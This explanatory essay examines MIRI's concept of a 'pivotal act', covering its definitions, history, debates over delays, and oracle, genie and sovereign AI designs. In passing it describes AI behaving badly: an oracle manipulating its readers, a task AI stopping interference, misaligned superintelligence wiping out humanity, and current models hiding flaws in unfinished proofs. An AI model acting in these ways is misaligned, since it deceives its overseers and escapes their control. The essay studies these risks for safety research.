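# The "pivotal act" in AI safety: what the term means and whether it requires a superintelligence

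## What problem was the idea of a pivotal act meant to solve?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively secures a good long-term future for humanity, or drastically raises the chance of one, usually by preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, the reference page for the term, gives the example of a group with an AI that can design and deploy molecular machinery. The group uses it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies, called uploads, on computers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each upload gets about 27 years of working time per calendar day, or nearly two centuries per week. The uploads still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely, and they might fail, but they no longer have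 to race other AI projects at equal speed.

The example sounds extravagant. Proponents wanted something so drastic because they had a particular view of how AI development goes wrong, which takes a few terms to explain.

### Alignment, narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that have good results for people when run. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* defines it in roughly this way, and treats making an AI want the right things as one part of the problem. Yudkowsky's standard for how good the results must be is low. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out one great engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for perfect goals or mathematical proof, and he thinks researchers are not on course to meet even this standard.

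A narrow AI is capable in one or a few domains, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as "AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. A system that outperformed every human chemist and chip designer but could not negotiate would not be an ASI under this wording.

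AI systems vary separately in breadth and level of ability, so narrow AI, AGI and ASI don't fall on a single line. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme grades the two separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Narrow systems get the same grades within their domain, so the Go program AlphaGo is a virtuoso narrow AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a version of the grid that lists the protein program AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, and keeps the label ASI for systems that are both superhuman and general. A system can therefore be superhuman without being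 superintelligent, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A system's ability also doesn't determine how much its operators let it do unsupervised. DeepMind's scheme has a third axis for autonomy, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as a matter of how humans and the system interact.

MIRI expects weak AIs to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and it does not expect AI to stay at the human level for long once it is general. One reason is that Go programs went, within about a year, from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Another is that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. Go is a favourable case for this kind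 of extrapolation, since a program can play any number of games against itself and the rules score every game, but the hardware argument does not depend on Go. MIRI concludes from these two arguments that systems with human-level generality would probably lead to ASI quickly. The discussion below therefore treats a project with AGI as one that may soon be able to destroy the world.

### Why one careful project does not protect the others

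MIRI believes that an ASI built with anything like today's understanding would pursue goals nobody intended and wipe out humanity in the process, though many researchers disagree. If MIRI is right and several organisations are working towards AGI, the danger remains even if the first to get there is careful. That organisation may know how to align its system, or may stop short of the dangerous level, but the others could still build an ASI that wipes out humanity.

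In a conversation on 5 September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was much more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky described how long the world might have to prevent disaster once AGI exists. In the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years, few enough that they could all decide not to scale it up to the point of disaster. After that, too many actors would have code that is lethal "if its intelligence dial is turned up", so somebody would have to act during that period to prevent disaster. *AGI Ruin* gives slightly different numbers, with five more actors able to destroy the world two years after the leader can, and explains why the capability spreads. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so actors with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power become able to do what only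 the leader could do before. Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

The numbers are guesses that Yudkowsky did not derive from a model. That may matter somewhat, but the argument still holds if the numbers change a lot.

The argument for a pivotal act requires only that latecomers build AGI before anyone has found a way to stop them or make their systems safe. It depends far more on the assumption that those systems would be lethal. If alignment turns out to be easy, and the methods spread along with the capability, then later AGIs are no more dangerous than the first and nobody has to stop the latecomers. Ngo leaned somewhat toward this view. He was not confident that humans would ever face the full difficulty of alignment, because he expected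 AIs to be doing most of the work by then.

If both assumptions hold, though, a safe AI that changes nothing is of no use. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Arbital gives a more serious example, in which somebody proposes to build only "oracles", AIs that answer questions. After learning that a clever enough oracle might manipulate the people who read its answers, the proposer restricts it to running inside three layers of simulation and outputting only formal proofs of given theorems in set theory. A separate program checks each proof and passes on a single 1 or 0 at a fixed time, so that the delay carries no information. This might well be safe, but nobody has a plan for using the knowledge that certain theorems have proofs to save the world from the next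 AI project.

According to Arbital, an alternative to aligned AI must be easier or safer than the easiest aligned AI that could do the job, and its success must open a clear path to a good outcome. The boxed theorem prover may be safer, but its success would not open such a path.

A more commercial version of the same hope is that companies will build voice assistants, because consumers want them, and leave general AI alone. Arbital responds by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Any number of low cards, such as voice assistants, can be dealt before an ace or a card that stops the deal turns up.

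The obvious alternative to a pivotal act is for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant described the difficulty as one of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the same danger, that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, that governments must enforce a global ban because the threat is global. It acknowledges that the agreement would fail if someone found a way to build AI with far less computing power. The two positions differ over whether governments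 can remove the danger.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some project could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) set out the idea in a fundraising post, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted, in which humanity works out the best long-run future and brings it about. Nobody knows enough to do this now, and anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of the future would probably get both the vision and the execution wrong. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period to improve its judgement and fully solve the alignment problem. That period cannot begin while the next AI project might kill everyone, because people would be making irreversible decisions under severe time pressure, so ending the acute risk period comes first. MIRI expected this to take some new technology, most likely one developed with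 a task AGI, meaning a general AI that carries out limited jobs and does nothing beyond them.

In this scheme, a pivotal act ends the acute risk period. It need not produce a good future by itself, but it has to give people time to work one out. LessWrong's *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, advises that the first AGI carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next ones from destroying the world six months later. The fifty uploads fit the scheme a little awkwardly, because making them does not end the acute risk period, and other projects could still build a lethal AI the following month. The uploads only make it much more likely that somebody ends the period well, so the definition has to include drastic changes in the odds as well as outright wins.

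The case for pivotal acts depends on this narrower sense of "acute risk period", but some writers use the phrase more broadly. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it as all the time during which it is possible to destroy civilisation, by nuclear war as well as by AI, until humanity has spread across the stars. By that definition, the period began long before anyone could build an AGI, and stopping dangerous AI would not be enough to end it.

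### How the term spread

The page on pivotal acts on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote background reading for the alignment field, dates from 2015. Few people seem to have used the term for some years after that. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that he only started hearing people discuss it in 2020. A commenter on the post guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the Arbital page describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Both are personal impressions, and no one appears to have counted how many people used the term.

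The change came with a series of chatroom conversations that MIRI's researchers held with outsiders from September 2021, among them Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. MIRI's index of the logs lists pivotal acts as a subject of the first exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and a later one has the term in its title. MIRI posted the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, on its site on 2 March 2022. On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong, with the need for a pivotal act as its sixth point. By February 2023 the term had its own section in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a research paper on AIs that only make predictions. The uses it considers for such AIs include producing safety research and finding arguments that would persuade other developers to slow down.

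Chat logs are a poor place to learn a definition, and MIRI deliberately left these ones raw. Raemon thinks that most people picked the term up from context and never read the Arbital page. In the logs they found Yudkowsky's stock example, self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU (the chips developers use to train AI). He chose it to convey how much power a pivotal act takes, and said in the same message that he did not plan to do it. New readers are still most likely to meet the term in the logs, because the Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts* page is a stub whose reading list begins with two of the 2021 conversations. A reader who starts there can easily conclude that "pivotal act" means a superintelligence disarming the world by force.

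That conclusion conflates three questions. One is what makes an act pivotal, which depends on the act's effect on the future, regardless of the means. Arbital lists a large enough increase in human intelligence as a candidate, whether or not an AI brings it about.

How capable an AI must be to carry out a pivotal act is an engineering question, and the answer could differ between acts. Even in the upload example, the AI may not have to be an ASI in MIRI's sense, since Arbital stipulates that it cannot model human minds in great detail.

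Who would hold the resulting power is a political question. Arbital has a separate entry on the temptations facing whoever owns an advanced AGI, with declaring oneself God-Emperor as the example. Making fifty uploads would be the same pivotal act, and would require the same AI, whether they worked for a private company or answered to a treaty organisation, but the rest of humanity would have good reason to care which.

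## What counts as a pivotal act under the standard definition?

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page also gives a more practical definition, which researchers were using by late 2021. Under this definition, a pivotal act is a good event that upsets the gameboard by either settling a win or drastically raising the probability of one. Winning here means reaching a future with most of the value it could have had.

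The billion-year horizon excludes events that matter enormously for a century but whose effects then fade. Curing cancer would be among the best things anyone has ever done, but Arbital doesn't count it as a pivotal act because the next AI project would be just as dangerous to people without cancer. Similarly, if robotic cars malfunctioned all at once and ran over pedestrians, Arbital wouldn't class that as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover.

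The two wordings pick out nearly the same acts, but they come apart when luck intervenes. Suppose somebody raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90%, and the bad outcome happens anyway. A billion years later the act has made no difference, so it was not pivotal by the first wording, although it was by the second. The second wording is the one people can use, since they have to choose what to do before they know how things turn out, and several of Arbital's examples only make sense with it. (Estimating the probabilities in advance is hard too, so people may honestly not know whether an act they are planning would be pivotal.)

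Neither wording mentions AI, force or secrecy. A law could be a pivotal act if it changed the odds enough, though people disagree about whether any real treaty could.

### The edit of November 2021

For about six years, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. In Arbital's old text, the word applied to any event that settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the conditions that would later determine the result. The first pivotal event it listed was an AI with the wrong values taking over the universe.

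The first Ngo–Yudkowsky log went up on LessWrong on 15 November 2021, according to the site's list of posts on pivotal acts. By the next day, a commenter who had been explaining the term to another reader had grown dissatisfied with it and, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewritten the Arbital page. The commenter complained that people often ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and that the answer changes completely if destroying the world counts, since destroying it looks far easier than saving it. The commenter also rarely needed one term for both kinds of act. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good kind, but hardly anyone used it.

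Since the edit, a pivotal act has to be good. Arbital now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for good and bad together. In older material, such as a text from 2016, "pivotal event" may well refer to an existential catastrophe.

The edit also removed the clause about changing the conditions that determine the result. The example of the fifty uploaded researchers had fitted that clause best, but it stayed on the page, presumably because better conditions for careful research also improve the chance of winning. How much a technology helps depends on what it lets people do. Arbital lists uploading humans as a potential pivotal act, but lists a very detailed scan of one human brain as a potential catastrophe, if the scan teaches researchers how the cortex works and somebody quickly builds a brain-like AI with the wrong values.

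### Why the term is guarded

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. According to the companion entry *guarded definition*, people guard a term when they expect pressure to stretch a concept, so they reserve the term for a narrow meaning and ask others not to broaden it. In the entry's example, a researcher named Alice argues that shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are a case of natural selection, since people are natural objects and they are selecting things, so an evolutionary biology programme should fund her paper on them. Bob's group then replaces the old phrase with "ecologically natural selection" for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice argues that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, she is being seriously rude, because Bob's group coined the phrase specifically to exclude them.

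Grants are the expected source of pressure to stretch the term "pivotal act". Arbital gives the example of a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers money for "AI safety". A researcher may then be tempted to propose a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. The researcher knows how to finish such papers, whereas nobody knows in advance whether they will make any progress on controlling something smarter than themselves. If the funder asks how the paper relates to extinction, the researcher can answer that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link may be true, but Arbital calls this a bait-and-switch because the threat of extinction makes the topic look important and the money then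 goes to work that hardly affects that threat.

Arbital's test for catching such arguments is whether the act is one of many contributions to a large pool of good things, such as economic growth, mathematical knowledge or friendliness between nations. Lorry drivers' jobs are one of thousands of influences on economic growth, which is one of many influences on whether countries race to build AI. The fifty uploads are different because without them there would be no uploads at all. They could do decades or centuries of unhurried research that nobody else could do, and according to Arbital, this alone might decide whether the first powerful AI achieves nearly all of the possible value or nearly none.

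This is a rule of thumb, not part of the definition. A contribution to a large pool could in principle be big enough to change humanity's odds, and Arbital claims only that this is unlikely. Arbital also concedes that people wouldn't need to sort acts into pivotal and non-pivotal if they could reliably measure how much each one helps. Without such measurements, almost anything can look relevant. For example, Google Maps shortens alignment researchers' commutes, and somebody could use a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it to smash the casing of a hostile superintelligence.

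Work can be valuable without being pivotal, though people sometimes take the narrow definition to mean otherwise. Raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point would help more people than almost anything in history, and Arbital describes such an improvement as highly desirable but doesn't call it pivotal. Arbital also predicts that without a strictly defined term, funders would end up paying for ordinary academic research that would have happened anyway. This is a plausible guess, but it is more open to doubt because Arbital supports it with reasoning and not with any record of grants.

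### Sorting the examples

Arbital also illustrates how large a change must be to count as pivotal by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, and black aces are ones that turn out badly. Suppose that 10% of the aces left in the deck are red. A card that raises the share to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues and a black ace may still come up. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealer by 1%. The deck also has a joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing, which is astronomically significant but not necessarily good, since it rules out the red aces as well.

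The examples leave a wide gap between one percentage point and eighty, and Arbital gives no threshold. People could agree that an act would raise the odds from 40% to 55% and still reasonably disagree about whether it raises them "drastically".

Three of Arbital's four lists include increases in human intelligence, placed according to their size. A hugely expensive method that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very clever, is not astronomically significant. An enhancement that makes the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than any ordinary human is a potential pivotal act. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 is a borderline case. Arbital doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the therapy would produce many more capable people without producing anyone better at the hardest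 problems than existing researchers. It would benefit mathematics, engineering and government, which makes it a contribution to several large pools, though an unusually big one.

The other borderline case is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. If its monitoring covered every AI project and lasted until people knew how to build safe AI, it would seem to qualify as a pivotal act. If the government collapsed after ten years, or missed one project, it would only have delayed the danger. The description leaves both possibilities open, so it's unclear whether such a government would qualify. An international ban on dangerous AI is a borderline case for the same reason.

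The theorem-checking oracle, an AI so tightly confined that it can only report whether given theorems have proofs, is a clearer case. It would advance mathematics a great deal, and mathematics is useful in alignment research, but the sceptical character in the dialogue where the oracle first appears argues from MIRI's experience that it would help MIRI little. Some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if they had always had such a machine, but MIRI's research would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work lies in thinking of the right theorems, not in proving them. Arbital adds that if somebody thought of a use for the oracle that led directly to a win, MIRI would make it a research priority.

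### Applying the test to the Riemann hypothesis

Arbital lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, among events that are not astronomically significant. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, an AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers confirmed that the proof is valid and proves the right statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In the announcement, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

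The theorem itself belongs where Arbital put it. It is a large contribution to mathematics, and somebody may eventually find a use for it or its methods in alignment research, but knowing that the hypothesis is true does not make anyone's AI safer or stop anyone from building a dangerous one. The case is also close to the oracle thought experiment, since the result was a machine-checkable proof of a statement that people had chosen in advance. (Claude was not locked away like the oracle, of course, and mathematicians will be able to read the proof and learn from it.)

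Yudkowsky thinks the event mattered far more for AI than for number theory. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had named a proof of the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other mathematical result. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a production line that might reach it. One week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

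Even if Yudkowsky is right about all of this, the proof is not a pivotal act, because a warning sign shows how much danger people are in but does not reduce it. If the news frightened governments into permanently stopping dangerous projects, stopping them would be the pivotal act. If the methods behind the proof lead to an AI that kills everyone, the proof will have been a step toward an existential catastrophe, which has been the term for the opposite of a pivotal act since 2021.

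In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would switch to research on mathematical AI at once if somebody could name a theorem whose proof would save the world. He had to invent an example, in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of a famous conjecture. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022), by the forum writer azsantosk, quotes the passage and tries to find a use that doesn't depend on aliens. It proposes applying a theorem-proving AI to finance, engineering and materials science to earn at least $100 billion, then spending the money on an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research and persuades or pressures people to stop. A reader answered that these are really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. That seems right, and they would also count separately under Arbital's test.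 If the plan worked, nearly all of the credit would go to the organisation, because the AI would only have added to the world's very large pool of money. Arbital lists making a billion dollars on the stock market among the events that don't count.

More recently, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* has argued that AI mathematicians could help alignment directly. It predicts a window in which anyone can call on the equivalent of brilliant doctoral students, and the bottleneck shifts from solving problems to posing them. Researchers would have to insist on formally verified proofs, because current models tend to hide or play down the flaws in proofs they can't complete. The argument is more optimistic than the oracle dialogue, but in both, the difficulty is that a human still has to work out which theorems are worth proving. If researchers used the window to solve alignment, they might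 well have carried out a pivotal act, and nothing in Arbital's test excludes that, but it would be a different achievement from proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much is a delay worth?

The definition is hardest to apply to acts that only postpone the danger. The following arithmetic illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that some project destroys the world, and that this danger lasts until researchers solve alignment, which takes 20 more years. Humanity's chance of surviving all 20 years is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Now suppose that somebody halts all dangerous AI projects for three years while alignment research continues at its normal speed, leaving 17 dangerous years. Alternatively, suppose that somebody finds a lasting way to cut the yearly risk from 20% to 1%.

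| What happens | Dangerous years | Risk per year | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 20 | 20% | 0.8²⁰, about 1% |
| Three-year halt first | 17 | 20% | 0.8¹⁷, about 2% |
| Lasting cut in yearly risk | 20 | 1% | 0.99²⁰, about 82% |

The halt nearly doubles humanity's chance of survival, but everybody still dies about 98 times out of 100. Arbital's criterion is how much more of the possible value people end up with, so a gain of one percentage point is small even when it doubles a tiny number. The halt therefore resembles the card that moves the odds from 50% to 51%. A halt alone would have to last about 17 of the 20 years to give even a 50% chance of survival. The lasting cut in risk resembles the card that changes 10% to 90%.

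The halt may be less valuable than it appears in the table. If researchers can only learn how to align advanced AIs by studying them, a halt on building them also delays safety work, and in the worst case the world still faces 20 dangerous years when the halt ends.

The fifty uploads would instead improve the odds by shortening the dangerous period, without changing the yearly risk. If fifty people could solve alignment in 20 years, copies of them running 10,000 times faster would need less than 18 hours. In practice they would probably have to wait for experiments on ordinary computers, and they might fail altogether, but even a few months of exposure is far better than 20 years. This example optimistically assumes that solving alignment ends the danger. In MIRI's scheme, someone still has to use the solution to protect the world from people who ignore it.

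Two people who accept Arbital's definition can still disagree about which acts are pivotal, because someone who thinks disaster is less likely will count fewer acts. If the yearly risk is 2%, humanity has a 67% chance of getting through the 20 years with no intervention, and a three-year halt raises this to 71%. No act could raise the 67% by more than 33 percentage points.

### When a short delay is enough

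Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. That usage has since appeared in introductory material. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, describes the typical pivotal act as one that uses powerful AI to reduce the risk of extinction, usually by significantly delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. It adds that Yudkowsky originally meant something more specific.

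One of the first replies to Arnold pointed out that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a good long-term outcome. For example, if someone has a second plan that is sure to work as long as humanity survives six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough.

In the illustration, whether a six-year halt is pivotal depends on the second plan. If alignment needs 20 more years, the halt leaves 14 dangerous years and raises the chance of survival from about 1% to about 4%, so it is not pivotal. If alignment needs only six more years, the chance of survival is 26% without a halt. The same six-year halt would then cover the whole dangerous period. It is pivotal in this case because survival is certain if the halt holds and the research finishes on time.

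Another commenter had such a pair in mind as a default: delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. They expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looks like, but still too hard to solve within OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world, which was then about six months.

The commenter with the six-year example still preferred acts that let people extend the delay for as long as they need, because plans that depend on doing something entirely new within a fixed number of years tend to go wrong. If the six-year plan in the example turns out to need twelve years, the halt ends halfway through. Humanity then faces six years at 20% risk per year and has a 26% chance of surviving, no better than under the original plan with no halt. The commenter thought that most of Yudkowsky's own examples allow for an extension.

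Arnold's complaint goes slightly too far if it means that a temporary delay can never count. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, which in the nice case would be only temporary. But the complaint fits the people Arnold seems to have had in mind. According to one reply in the thread, the people who called delays pivotal had no second plan and had not realized they needed one until somebody told them.

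Other commenters debated whether anyone has the right to guard the term's meaning. One stopped reading the Arbital page partway through, irritated by its synonyms and deprecated terms, and objected that a few people can't make something rude by saying so, because rudeness depends on much wider agreement. This reader saw the page as an attempt, perhaps unintentional, to control how others think about the subject. Arnold agreed that the page did some of this but thought the reaction excessive, since Yudkowsky had invented the term and people were discussing it only because he had started to. Another commenter asked how a field could ever have precise technical terms if anyone could blur them when convenient.

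The most practical suggestion came from a commenter who proposed using duller words. "Pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist might write, so people assume they understand it and use it loosely. The commenter's deliberately ugly alternative, "gigayear benefit", would avoid that problem. Another commenter proposed acronyms, but someone objected that they soon become hard to tell apart. A third thought writers should say which meaning they intend, and one critic wanted to drop the term. Arnold's post seems to have done little to stop the drift in meaning, and readers who see the term outside MIRI's circle still have to check whether the writer means more than a delay.

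### Does a pivotal act have to buy time?

A stricter version of the question came up in October 2024 under a LessWrong post by Thomas Cederborg, originally called "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time". Cederborg imagines a limited AI that shuts down all competing AI projects and uploads a design team. The team would then have no outside rivals, but he argues that it might still have to hurry, because pressures within the project could force somebody to launch a sovereign (an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own) before anyone has worked out which goals would be good. He concludes that research on those goals should start now rather than wait for a calm period that may never come.

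John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the title. He wrote that something that does not buy ample time is not a pivotal act, and reminded Cederborg that Arbital warns about pressure to water down the term. Martin Randall replied with Arbital's own example of the fifty uploads, which would not by themselves save the world but would greatly improve its chances. Wentworth marked his agreement with Randall's reply. Other readers kept voting in agreement with Wentworth's original comment, which puzzled Cederborg.

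Randall has the better reading of the text, although the uploads are not the best evidence for it. They gain almost no calendar time but centuries of working time, and Arbital stresses that the researchers would otherwise lack "practically-unlimited time to check their work", so Wentworth could have cited the example for his own reading. Human intelligence enhancement is clearer evidence for Randall's. Much smarter researchers would not slow down any rival project, and they would experience time at the same speed as everyone else, yet Arbital counts a strong enough enhancement as a potential pivotal act. Neither wording of the definition mentions time, so an act that settled the matter in an afternoon would satisfy both.

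Wentworth's rule does work for acts whose only benefit is a delay. A shutdown of rival projects doesn't meet the definition if it ends before anyone can use the extra time, for the same reason as the three-year halt in the illustration. People often treat "pivotal act" as another name for a shutdown, perhaps because shutdowns are the examples they discuss most. Cederborg collected several instances of this usage, including one from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning for pivotal acts. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch describes a pivotal act more broadly, as a single, large, world-changing act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. His description still differs from Arbital's definition, which requires a drastic improvement in the odds but doesn't say that a single act has to achieve it alone.

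Cederborg replaced "Pivotal Act AI" in his title with a phrase about shutting down all rival AI projects, although one commenter said he had used the term correctly and urged him to keep the old title. He did not accept Wentworth's rule, and worked out a second scenario to show that a frantic rush can follow an unambiguous pivotal act. He changed the title because a pivotal act has to be good, and he had never meant to imply that launching his imaginary AI would be good. By shutting down every rival, the AI would make extinction much less likely. But it would also make it more likely that somebody succeeds in building a powerful AI with exactly the goals they chose, and some of those goals could lead to a future that Cederborg considers far worse than extinction.

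## What kind of AI was supposed to carry one out?

The definition of a pivotal act doesn't specify who or what performs it, but MIRI's researchers had a fairly specific kind of machine in mind. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act could be performed by an AI that is "a whole lot safer to build" because it doesn't do some other things. The AI has to be both safe to build and capable enough to prevent a catastrophe. A theorem checker in a sealed box meets only the first requirement, and nobody knows how to build an AI that would run the world wisely.

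Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, list as an open problem whether an AI can be both limited and relevant. They suggest several ways in which a task might suit a limited AI. People might be able to specify the finished result very precisely, or the AI might need only algorithms that its developers understand and that it never rewrites. Or the AI might have so few options that people can foresee what it could do, even though one of those options is a solution they would never have found themselves. Their page also has a heading for everything that goes wrong when somebody eagerly proposes an AI that "does X", but that section contains only a note to fill it in later.

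### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The usual names for the candidates come from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may be very long-term.

The names sound like ranks of power, but they describe how an AI gets its goals. The notes of an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, point out that an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world would be a sovereign, and so would the reader, if the reader were artificial. One member of the group sorted everyday machines in the same way, with pocket calculators as oracles, industrial robots as genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. (The member also called self-driving cars sovereigns, which is doubtful, since somebody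 still tells the car where to go.)

Bostrom thinks the line between genies and sovereigns is thin, and that each type can more or less imitate the others. If people ask an oracle for blueprints and build from them, they get much of what a genie would have given them. A genie ordered to do whatever is best for the next thousand years is a sovereign. An oracle also isn't automatically harmless. The reading group's notes quote an old argument by Yudkowsky that a superhuman oracle has to plan how to acquire knowledge and improve its own code, so it pursues goals even if its only output is text.

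Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the name "task AGI" for Bostrom's genie, and requires that the AI can complete each order with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Suppose the order is to paint a car pink. If the AI's score keeps rising with every pink car, it has a reason to paint all the cars in the world and to stop anyone who interferes. It no longer has that reason if the score stops rising after one car. Arbital counts oracles as a subtype of task AGI, since answering a question is also a bounded task.

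Arbital gives several reasons why a task AGI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant, both before and during the task. It needs only enough power for that task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its developers also don't have to give it a complete account of what is good. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine so that it doesn't kill the patients is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. Still, in Arbital's words, the change might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also makes the users a bigger problem, because they will be tempted to misuse a task AGI for as long as they can give it orders.

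Asking users to approve a plan offers limited protection. The reading group's notes describe a genie that previews its plan for users but has misunderstood what they want. The preview has to be a summary, and the genie doesn't know which omitted details would horrify them.

In the comments on Arbital's page, a commenter addressed as Paul, almost certainly Paul Christiano, doubted that genies are much safer than the alternatives. He described a pseudo-genie that usually predicts what its operators would order and only occasionally checks with them. If the original genie is safe, he argued, the pseudo-genie can only fail catastrophically by predicting badly, and even a poor predictor wouldn't guess that its operators want to be killed. A real genie needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision. If people need AI advice to make those decisions, and the advisers need human decisions of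 their own, the human effort required can grow exponentially.

The respondent, presumably Yudkowsky, replied that some things are much easier to teach than others. An AI could learn to make a burrito while disturbing little else, without being able to predict what humans would think of the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. The respondent thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than this kind of careful genie, but also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its developers specify, and that a sovereign is only 1% harder. So even the defender of task AGI wasn't certain that restricting an AI to tasks would help much.

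### Choosing the act that is easiest to align

MIRI's rule is to choose whichever act would end the acute risk period using the AI that is easiest for developers to align. In its 2017 strategy, MIRI hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with the bare minimum of capabilities for the job. It expected that a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks would be enough.

The easiest pivotal act to align an AI for is probably the one that requires the least cognitive ability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that every additional capability developers have to align adds difficulty and more ways to fail. MIRI wanted developers to keep the system weak and also to over-engineer it for safety. Bensinger writes that a good plan should work or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. He wrote the post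 partly because readers had taken "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if MIRI wanted developers to do a little safety work and launch.

The minimality principle can favour acts that look alarming. As Arbital presents it, the principle compares plans by how dangerous the AI's thinking has to be, which may have little to do with how risky its physical actions appear. Suppose one AI stops dangerous AI projects by persuading the world's governments to ban them, and another does so by designing microscopic machines that disable the projects' computers. The first plan involves only conversation, but to carry it out reliably the AI would need a detailed understanding of what moves particular people, and the same understanding would let it manipulate its own operators. The second plan is much more drastic, but most of the thinking is about chemistry and machinery, so the principle could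 well favour it.

The principle also applies inside the AI. If it is dangerous for an AI to search every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal, its developers might confine routine searches to one field. Wider searches would be rare. The AI would need permission to start one, and operators would check the results before it continued.

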